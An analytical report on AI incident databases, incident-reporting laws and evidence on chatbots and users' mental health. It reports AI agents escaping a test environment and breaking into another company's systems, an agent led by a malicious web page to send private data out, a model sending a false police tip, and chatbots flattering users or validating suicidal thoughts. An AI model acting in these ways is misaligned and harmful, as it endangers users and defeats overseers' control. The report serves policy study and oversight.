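The database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system played an important part. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record what sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. The database lists dangers that have not yet produced an event, such as a security flaw that researchers demonstrate in a laboratory, in a separate category called "issues".

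The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, automates nearly all of this work, as its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains. A news-intelligence service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups that mention AI, roughly 1,000 a day. A small language model discards the irrelevant ones, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the group takes the majority label, so a group first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. Another model writes the title, summary and severity from three articles, then compares the new entry with the ten most similar existing ones to catch duplicates. The overview gives the number of new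 entries a day as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

The OECD defines an incident as an event that causes actual harm, which can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It classes anything that "could plausibly lead" to such harm as a hazard. If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose and a pharmacist catches it, the AI Incident Database would therefore record an incident, while the OECD would classify the event as a hazard. If the chatbot's own safety filter catches the mistake, the AI Incident Database would usually record nothing, because its editors don't count an event as near harm when a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

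Around mid-2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. In March, the AI Incident Database had held 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports, according to a figure in Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

Some of the gap between the two databases comes from their methods. The monitor gathers articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. An inquest or trial a year after a death can therefore appear as a second incident. *Whose Risks Count?* combined both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and found 9,001 distinct incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The monitor contributed 6,129 of these after the researchers removed entries without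 actual harm and merged those that duplicated the other two databases. That is about a third fewer than it had listed a few months earlier.

### Rating severity, and harms with no event

In an incident database, a fatal crash and a false accusation by a chatbot can each be one entry, so the number of entries is a poor measure of the amount of harm. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tries to correct for this by rating every entry in the AI Incident Database. Its *Harm Taxonomy* describes how a language model reads the reports and scores 13 kinds of harm, including physical harm, property damage, financial loss and violations of human rights, on five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". The tracker's developers say that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. "Negligible" also covers incidents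 with no reported harm of that type, so the rating does not necessarily mean that a minor harm occurred.

The tracker's makers state that the scale rates individual incidents and so misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement. Better scoring could not solve this, because such harms may never be entered in the tracker as incidents.

Two years after its launch, the AI Incident Database had a backlog of submissions that described risks but no event. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) attributed the backlog to a definition of an incident that was too "eventy".

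Some harms fit the definition but are hard to count. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many of the children went into foster care, and the government resigned. The database has a single entry for the scandal, but editors could have made one for every family. It is hard to say which would be right, or on what date the harm began or ended.

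Under the current rules, editors also file a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying particular cases. A careful study showing that a product harmed one user in a hundred would be an issue, even though a news story about one of those users could be an incident. This is a reasonable way to run an archive of events, but anyone who counts only the incidents will leave out some of the best evidence of harm.

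### What a rising count can mean

Neither database records exposure, so a rising count does not show whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to find out. The analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using direct measurements if they exist, indirect evidence if they don't, and expert judgement as a last resort. If the highest plausible value is more than a hundred times the lowest, the analyst gives no estimate.

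Their worked example concerns American conversations in which users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count it as harm when the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The table compares their estimates with what the two databases held on the subject.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, all matching entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
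| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| OECD monitor, distinct individual cases | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The problem grew almost tenfold or shrank by nearly half, depending on the row of the table. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about the problem from the 77 entries, which left three cases. The last two rows differ because the number of relevant conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. Each conversation became safer on average while total harm still rose, a combination they call "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, they estimate a 59% probability that this label is right, a 10% probability that harm per conversation was rising too, and a 32% probability that the data cannot settle it.

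Even 59% may be too high. Mengesha and colleagues took their key figures from OpenAI, on how often users show signs of suicidal planning and how well its models respond, and applied them to every chatbot. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so the estimate increasingly covers products that OpenAI did not measure. Companion chatbots popular with teenagers may not have improved at all.

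In this framework a database count is a lower bound, since the true harm cannot be less than the harm on record. This is a sensible use of the databases if duplicates and false allegations are removed first. A raw count of 77 would have been a bad lower bound when there were only three cases. The bound is also very loose here, because it rests on a few tragedies that reached the press, while the estimate covers millions of conversations, most of which nobody else saw. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the bound usually has little effect on the result at present levels of reporting.

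They describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and pass the record on, and then the people who run the database have to pick it up and judge it in scope. Losses at each stage multiply. If a dramatic kind of harm had a 90% chance of passing each filter and a subtle kind had a 50% chance, 53% of the dramatic events (0.9⁶) would reach the database but only 1.6% of the subtle ones (0.5⁶). The dramatic harm would look 34 times as common even if the two were equally frequent.

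Press interest also changes over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted the monitor's entries into 14 themes and found that some themes' share of coverage grew, others' shrank, and others came and went. Companies do little to fill the gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* found that they had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents it matched to them. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat a lack of entries for a country or an industry as evidence that no incidents happened there.

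### What incidents involving children reveal

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, shows the uses and limits of incident records for research. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of the incidents. After a pilot, two people independently coded each incident for harm to the individual child, harm to a wider population, and the main failure that led to the incident, then settled their disagreements.

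The most common individual harms were to dignity and identity (475 incidents) and to psychological health (409). Sexualised images and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. The main failure was usually in how people deployed, designed or governed the product.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, product design and governance | 779 | 59% |
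| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model errors | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

A weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The detector's error was ordinary, but it became serious because nobody had to confirm the alert before armed officers responded. A test of the detector's accuracy would not have revealed this missing step.

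The coders agreed only moderately about failures, scoring 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.8 for firm conclusions. They disagreed most about whether a deployment broke social norms or broke rules, and whether a use was improper or malicious. In both cases, the categories they confused are in the same row of the table, so the broad split is more reliable than the finer categories.

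The study also reports that harm to one child is frequently linked to harm to many. In 2023, for example, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates, and the images spread through messaging groups. The girls had never used the app, so controls on what its users may see could not have protected them. Incident data can therefore identify victims whom tests of a chatbot's replies to its user would miss. However, the study does not establish how often individual harm spreads. Its coding scheme asked for a population-level harm in every incident, and the coders recorded one in all but two, so some link between individual and population-level harm was bound to appear.

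The researchers warn against reading their totals as a ranking of dangers to children, because people seldom report slow harms. The study probably under-counts emotional dependence, subtle persuasion and long-term damage to a child's ability to manage emotions. When a slow harm is recorded, it is often because it ended in something sudden, as in the lawsuits over deaths after long relationships with chatbots. Such cases show that the slow process can be dangerous, but they provide little information about the far larger number of children for whom it doesn't go that far.

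### Finding how harm happens

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms by which deploying AI leads to harm. They single out integration harms and failures of human oversight, both of which a developer could miss by working only on the model.

CSET also concluded that, so far, the risk of harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities, since many incidents involve simple systems built for one purpose. The records don't establish this, because simple systems have been in wide use for longer and could account for many incidents even if each use were fairly safe. But the records do show that a law covering only the most capable models would miss much of the harm already documented.

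News reports are a particularly poor guide to the causes of incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools on their own. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an agent that reads a malicious web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The developer may have filtered the agent's inputs badly, the user may have given it access to unsafe sites, or the agent may have misread its instructions. To tell which happened, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of its tools. Public databases rarely have any of these, because companies regard them as sensitive. Even full access may not be enough to find the cause. For example, OpenAI was unsure why an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter users excessively.

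### When the law requires a report

Reporting laws could provide information about incidents that journalists cannot get, if the laws cover the right events. Fischer and Presta (2026) compare the main reporting laws in *AI Goes Off Script*. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report an AI agent that escapes its controls, so the reporting duties in the US come from state laws.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | How fast |
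|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incident | National authorities | Fixed deadlines |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Providers | Serious incident | EU AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
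| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | DIGIT, a new state agency | 72 hours |

A "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act is one that leads to death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" more narrowly. The term covers death or injury resulting from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or from loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

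In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The break-in would almost certainly count as an incident under the AI Incident Database's rules. California officials said that it fell below their state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. New York's law sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's, but it probably would not have required a report either, even if it had been in force.

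Whether EU law required a report is less clear. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act required a report, because the intrusion caused no death, injury or serious damage of the listed kinds. The European Commission includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents in its guidance, but that guidance isn't binding.

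The California threshold is weak because it depends mostly on how an event turned out. The failure to contain the agents would have been just as bad if they had reached a hospital, and a regulator trying to prevent such failures has good reason to want to know about the Hugging Face incident. A threshold based on injury makes more sense for deciding who owes compensation.

The American laws also apply only to the developers of the largest models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that RAISE identifies these models by their training cost and computing power, without considering how people later use them. A weaker model that controls a company's payments could do more damage than a powerful one that only answers questions. Developers also can't observe how a model behaves after they release it for anyone to run. Matias and Zhang would base the reporting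 duty on a system's autonomy, setting and tools, and extend it to businesses that deploy AI.

These laws will also add little to the public databases. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU report to authorities, which have no duty to pool or publish the reports, and the state laws don't require publication either. American securities law does require public disclosure, but only of risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* found that companies' filings to investors covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Customers and courts can punish a company for a failed product, but they seldom punish one for a harm spread thinly across the public.

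Reporting deadlines generally run from the day a company discovers an incident, so they don't limit how long discovery takes. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A 15-day deadline might have made no difference, because nearly all of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the tip.

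### Near misses and the problem of volume

GovAI proposes requiring developers to report near misses and extending reporting to incidents during training, testing and internal use, where the Hugging Face intrusion began. Sufficiently serious events would get an independent investigation, which the EU's rules do not currently require. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent's actions to its source, so that investigations are possible. They would also have to plan repairs, undergo a follow-up check that the repairs were made, and share the lessons with competitors. GovAI also suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

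Near misses are valuable partly because they outnumber harmful incidents. Suppose that an industry has 200 near misses and two harmful incidents a year, and that a new safeguard halves both. A fall from two incidents to one is weak evidence that the safeguard works, because one or none would occur by luck in 41% of years without it. A fall from 200 near misses to 100 would be about seven standard deviations, which is too large to be luck. But near misses can show whether a safeguard reduces harm only if they have similar causes to harmful incidents, and if companies keep reporting the same share of them. A company that starts looking harder will find more near misses, so a regulator that holds high counts against companies will encourage them to stop looking.

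Matias and Zhang describe how, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. One company's account of an event below California's threshold prompted the search.

In October 2026, three US federal agencies moved towards this position by publishing voluntary guidance on what they call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's safeguards. Hoefer notes that these count even if they affect nobody outside the company. A control near miss stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The guidance sets up channels for reporting both.

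The main objection to a low reporting threshold is that trivial reports would overwhelm regulators and make the important ones hard to find. Editors of the AI Incident Database face the same risk on a smaller scale, and Atherton and McGregor tell them not to count every software defect as an incident. The objection is very strong for mass-market products. The figures that Mengesha and colleagues use imply that, in late 2025, ChatGPT alone responded badly in roughly 100,000 conversations a week with users who showed signs of suicidal planning (0.15% of 850 million weekly users, times 8%). No regulator could investigate that many reports, and reading them one by one would be a poor way to learn whether the product was improving.

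The objection that reports would overwhelm officials is much weaker for escapes and intrusions by the most advanced agents, because few companies develop such agents. If five developers each reported 20 near misses a week, and an official spent four hours on each, the work would take about 20,800 hours a year, or a dozen full-time staff. These numbers are invented, but the true workload would have to be many times larger to be unmanageable. Officials could also read most reports quickly and fully investigate only the worst, as GovAI proposes.

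The threshold for reporting should therefore depend on how common the event is. Developers should report rare failures of control individually, even when nobody gets hurt. For common harms, regulators would learn more from regular figures on how often those harms occur and how much people use the product. For harms that are very widespread or too private for anyone to report, Mengesha and colleagues similarly recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

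Getting companies to report candidly may be harder than building the capacity to handle their reports. A good report explains what failed, when engineers knew about it and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want exactly this information. Legal protection would make companies more willing to write such reports, but if it is too broad, it could prevent victims from proving their case. One compromise would be to bar the report itself from court but allow the underlying logs and testimony, though a company might still fear that its report would show opponents where to look for evidence.

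## Chatbots and users' mental health

Much of what the public knows about how chatbots respond to people in crisis comes from logs that families have brought to court after a death. These logs are detailed but cover only a few users. OpenAI has also published rates for all its users, and researchers have run controlled trials, but the evidence does not yet show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of people who come to serious harm.

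### The deaths and the lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), describes the case as the first wrongful-death suit against the company. The complaint alleges that the model GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to Fortune (2025), it also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

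OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts dating back to several years before he first used it.

In February 2026, a judge grouped the case with eleven others against OpenAI, although Adam's father objected (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). By December the group had grown to 33 cases (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The families and OpenAI were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which matters because someone harmed by a defective product can often win without proving that its maker was careless.

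In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The suit concerned Character.AI, an app on which users talk with invented characters. A federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, but the family later settled through mediation, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026), so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

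Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. State attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the app had more than 20 million monthly users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to the court's approval.

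### Evidence from a single case

The Raine logs can show what ChatGPT wrote and which safeguards failed. According to the complaint, as summarised in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If this is right, the software repeatedly detected the danger, but the conversations continued. The problem was then what OpenAI had decided should happen after a flag, which a more accurate detector would not have fixed.

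OpenAI has acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows longer (quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*). A chatbot might give a hotline number at the first mention of suicide but a dangerous answer many messages later. Testers who try one message at a time would miss this. In May 2026, the company announced an update meant to recognise risk that builds up gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*).

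According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. This count is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because a reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline also counts as a mention. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals does not settle the case either, because a hundred good replies do not excuse a dangerous one. Neither number shows what the individual replies said, so anyone judging the case has to read them.

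A lawsuit can also uncover causes inside a company. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the parents' amended complaint, alleges that before Adam's death, OpenAI twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement. Internal documents could confirm or refute this. If they confirm it, the case would resemble the 2018 Uber crash, in which investigators of one death found that the company was under pressure to make its product look good.

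It is impossible to tell from any log whether Adam would have lived without ChatGPT. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he was in danger anyway, but they do not rule out that the chatbot contributed, because a bad reply is most likely to harm people already at risk. Even if a court reaches a verdict on this for one person, it cannot work out from that case how often the same thing happens.

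Even a long list of deaths would not show whether a chatbot raises or lowers the number of suicides among its users. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 had died by suicide at the same rate, there would have been about 74,000 deaths in a year, or 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. If ChatGPT prevented a tenth of those deaths, more than 66,000 families would still lose someone who had used it, and some would find disturbing conversations. If it instead caused a tenth more, about 81,000 families would lose someone, and a few dozen lawsuits would be consistent with either figure.

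### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October, gave the first rates for the company's whole user base. It estimated how many users showed signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week, and how far an update to GPT-5 had reduced the share of replies that fell short of the company's guidelines. The numbers of people in the third column are based on OpenAI's weekly users at the time, of whom there were more than 800 million according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

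| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Fall in inadequate replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 80% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, and they cover only a single week. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million, and if they were different people each week, it would be 62 million. The actual total must be somewhere in between, but weekly figures are not enough to work it out.

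Rare conditions are hard to count by machine. Suppose that 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and says that small differences in method can change its figures considerably, and that future measurements may not be comparable with these. The figures are still used, however, and the 2026 estimate by Mengesha and colleagues that harm per conversation was falling depends on them.

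These rates don't measure harm or benefit. A user counts the same way whether they arrived in distress, became distressed while using ChatGPT, or felt better after a conversation. Comparing users with everyone else is also difficult. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, about 3.7 million adults, or 1.4%, said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each episode lasted a week, about 0.03% of adults would be in one at any time. If each lasted ten weeks, the figure would be 0.27%. OpenAI's 0.15% lies between the two, so it could be higher or lower than would be expected among people who never use a chatbot. OpenAI's users also live all over the world, and many people never tell a chatbot about such thoughts.

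The last column of the table compares outcomes with those of the August 2025 version of GPT-5, but the outcome measured is the quality of the replies, and nobody followed the users to find out how they fared. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The update probably made ChatGPT safer, since the clinicians' ratings, the automated tests and OpenAI's estimates from real use all showed improvement, but it is unknown how much the update reduced harm to people.

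### Trials of chatbot use

A randomised trial avoids the problem that distressed people may seek out chatbots. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, reported one in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

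Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent. The voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Across all groups, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

This last result is the weakest of the three, though news reports often cited it as evidence that chatbots make people lonely. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the version and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, so the link may exist because lonely people talked more. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without it.

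In *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model behaved as if seeking a relationship with its user, in trials with about 3,500 people. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet became more attached to them and keener to have an AI companion in future. Heavy use brought no detectable improvement in psychological or social health. This is better evidence of dependence than a correlation with hours of use, because the researchers controlled the behaviour they suspected of causing it. But a month is short compared with the relationships described in the lawsuits.

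The best evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers built for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested it on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 people access for four weeks and put 104 on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a standard symptom questionnaire fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group. The difference was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for any treatment of depression. Anxiety and worries about eating also fell more in the Therabot group.

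The trial provides only limited evidence about ordinary chatbots. The researchers had trained Therabot on therapeutic conversations that experts helped write, and staff monitored its messages. Staff stepped in more than two dozen times to follow up on safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts or to correct an unsuitable reply. A teenager alone with a general-purpose chatbot has neither protection. People on a waiting list also know they are not being treated, which can make a treatment look better than it would against a convincing placebo.

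### Helping most users and harming a few

A chatbot can do well in trials like these and still be dangerous to some people. Suppose that 1,000 people use one, that 990 of them improve by 2 points on a symptom scale and that 10 get worse by 20 points. The average improvement is

(990 × 2 − 10 × 20) ÷ 1,000 = 1.78 points

The ten people who became seriously ill barely change the average. Trials should publish the share of users who got much worse alongside the average, so that readers can see such cases.

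A trial this small would probably miss rarer harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a group of 106 would have a 90% chance of including nobody it harmed (0.999¹⁰⁶). A rate of one in 10,000 would be very low for a medical treatment, but among 800 million users it would mean 80,000 people harmed. Trials of this kind also usually exclude people in acute crisis, the people the lawsuits are about.

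Deaths are harder still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in a rare event, at the usual standard of significance, each arm of a trial needs about

n = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

people, where r₁ and r₂ are the rates in the two arms. With a yearly suicide rate of 9 in 100,000, detecting a doubling would take about 260,000 people in each arm for a year. Detecting a rise of one-tenth would take about 18 million. No university could run such a trial. A company could come closer, because it already releases updates to some users before others. If it chose the order at random, it could compare the two groups' later signs of crisis, and with consent and strict privacy rules, health services could check hospital records too.

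Incidents are often the only early sign of a rare and severe effect that averages can miss, just as doctors' reports of single patients can reveal a side effect that a drug trial missed. Regulators do not ban every drug with such a side effect. They may instead warn patients, restrict who can take it or require monitoring. A chatbot provider could similarly route conversations with repeated warning flags to a trained person, without necessarily reducing the benefit to other users.

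### Dependence and time with other people

Incident records mostly miss slower changes across a population, but these changes could still matter because so many people use chatbots. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of American adolescents had used AI companions.

The data on dependence consist mainly of OpenAI's 0.15% and the month-long trials. Neither shows whether people who feel attached to a chatbot are worse off for it. A direct test would be to pay a random half of regular users to stop for a while. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this with about 2,700 Facebook users in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. Those who left for four weeks spent more time with friends and family, and their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. An effect that small would be unnoticeable in any one person but could add up to a great deal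 over hundreds of millions of people. The same design would show whether people who depend on chatbots are better or worse off without them.

The evidence on loneliness is mixed. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. They measured feelings just after a conversation and over about a week, so their results do not contradict the correlation that Fang and colleagues found in heavy users. A chatbot might relieve loneliness in the short term but, over a year, replace the effort of making friends. It might also give a shy person practice at talking to people. Only studies much longer than four weeks could distinguish between these possibilities.

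Even a long trial could miss part of the effect. If a teenager confides in a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend loses a conversation too, whether or not the friend uses a chatbot. When researchers assign people individually, friends end up in both groups, so these losses partly cancel out in the comparison. Researchers can address this by assigning whole schools or towns, but they then need far more people because pupils at the same school resemble one another. With 200 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.02 between pupils at the same school, a trial would need about five times as many pupils as one that assigned them individually (1 + 199 × 0.02). Such trials are expensive, but education researchers run them regularly.

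### How training on approval produces flattery

Flattery is the population-level claim with the clearest mechanism. Developers show people pairs of replies, or collect their ratings, and train a second model to predict which reply people will approve of. They then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score well. If people slightly prefer agreement to correction, this process can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In a common version of the method,

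odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(d ÷ β)

Here d is the difference in score between a reply that agrees and one that doesn't, and β sets how strongly the method penalises the chatbot for departing from its earlier behaviour. In an invented example, raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time and β is 0.1. Then d is ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2, and the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e^(d/β), which is about e², or 7.4. A chatbot that used to agree half the time would now agree 88% of the time. A slight preference among raters can therefore make a chatbot agree much more often without anyone intending it.

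In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users so much. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company's later account, suggested that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped to weaken the signal that had limited flattery. Small trials of the update with users had looked positive. The outcome comparison therefore seems to have favoured the worse model because it measured users' approval.

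Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how flattery from AI models affects people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, including when the user described deceiving someone. They also ran three experiments with about 2,400 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. After a single conversation with a flattering model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again.

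This is strong evidence because the experiments directly varied how flattering the chatbot was, and their participants were not especially vulnerable. It also shows harm to the other person in the quarrel, whom neither incident records nor user surveys would include. It is uncertain whether the effect lasts, because Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, and people who feel justified at first may still apologise later. A better test would give people either a more or a less flattering chatbot for several months, then question them and their partners and friends.

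Flattery also connects the individual cases to the wider claim, because it could plausibly make most people slightly more stubborn and also confirm the false beliefs of a person with psychosis. Every user of a model is exposed to the same tendency, so these failures are correlated, and one change in training could reduce them all. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight US states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege it used flattery and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users and build dependency. Their complaints also accuse its products of encouraging paranoia and delusions. The experiments directly support the effect on stubbornness. Evidence that flattery confirms the false beliefs of people with psychosis still comes mostly from individual cases, and nobody knows how many people are affected.

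### Seeking help, and people with no other care

Chatbots may also change how people seek help. If it becomes normal to tell a chatbot about a problem first, some people may never tell a doctor, while others may find it easier to do so after practising. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 12 to 21 in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and over 90% of those had found it helpful. The survey shows that the habit is common, but not that the advice helped, because people are poor judges of this, especially if they like being agreed with.

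A study of England's health service shows how to measure the effect on formal care. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) compared clinics that let patients refer themselves through a chatbot with similar clinics that did not. Referrals rose by 15% at clinics with the chatbot and 6% at those without, and the increase was especially large among ethnic minorities. This chatbot was designed to bring people into treatment, so a general-purpose one might have the opposite effect. Researchers could find out by tracking referrals in places where schools or health services introduce chatbots at different times.

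The main argument against these worries is that chatbots reach people who would otherwise get no help. Roughly half of American adults with a mental illness receive no treatment in a given year, according to the federal government's survey, and a chatbot is cheap, private and available at any hour. For these people, the waiting-list group in the Therabot trial is the right baseline. If a general-purpose chatbot gave a few million of them even a quarter of Therabot's benefit, it would relieve a great deal of suffering, and a ban prompted by a handful of deaths would bring that suffering back.

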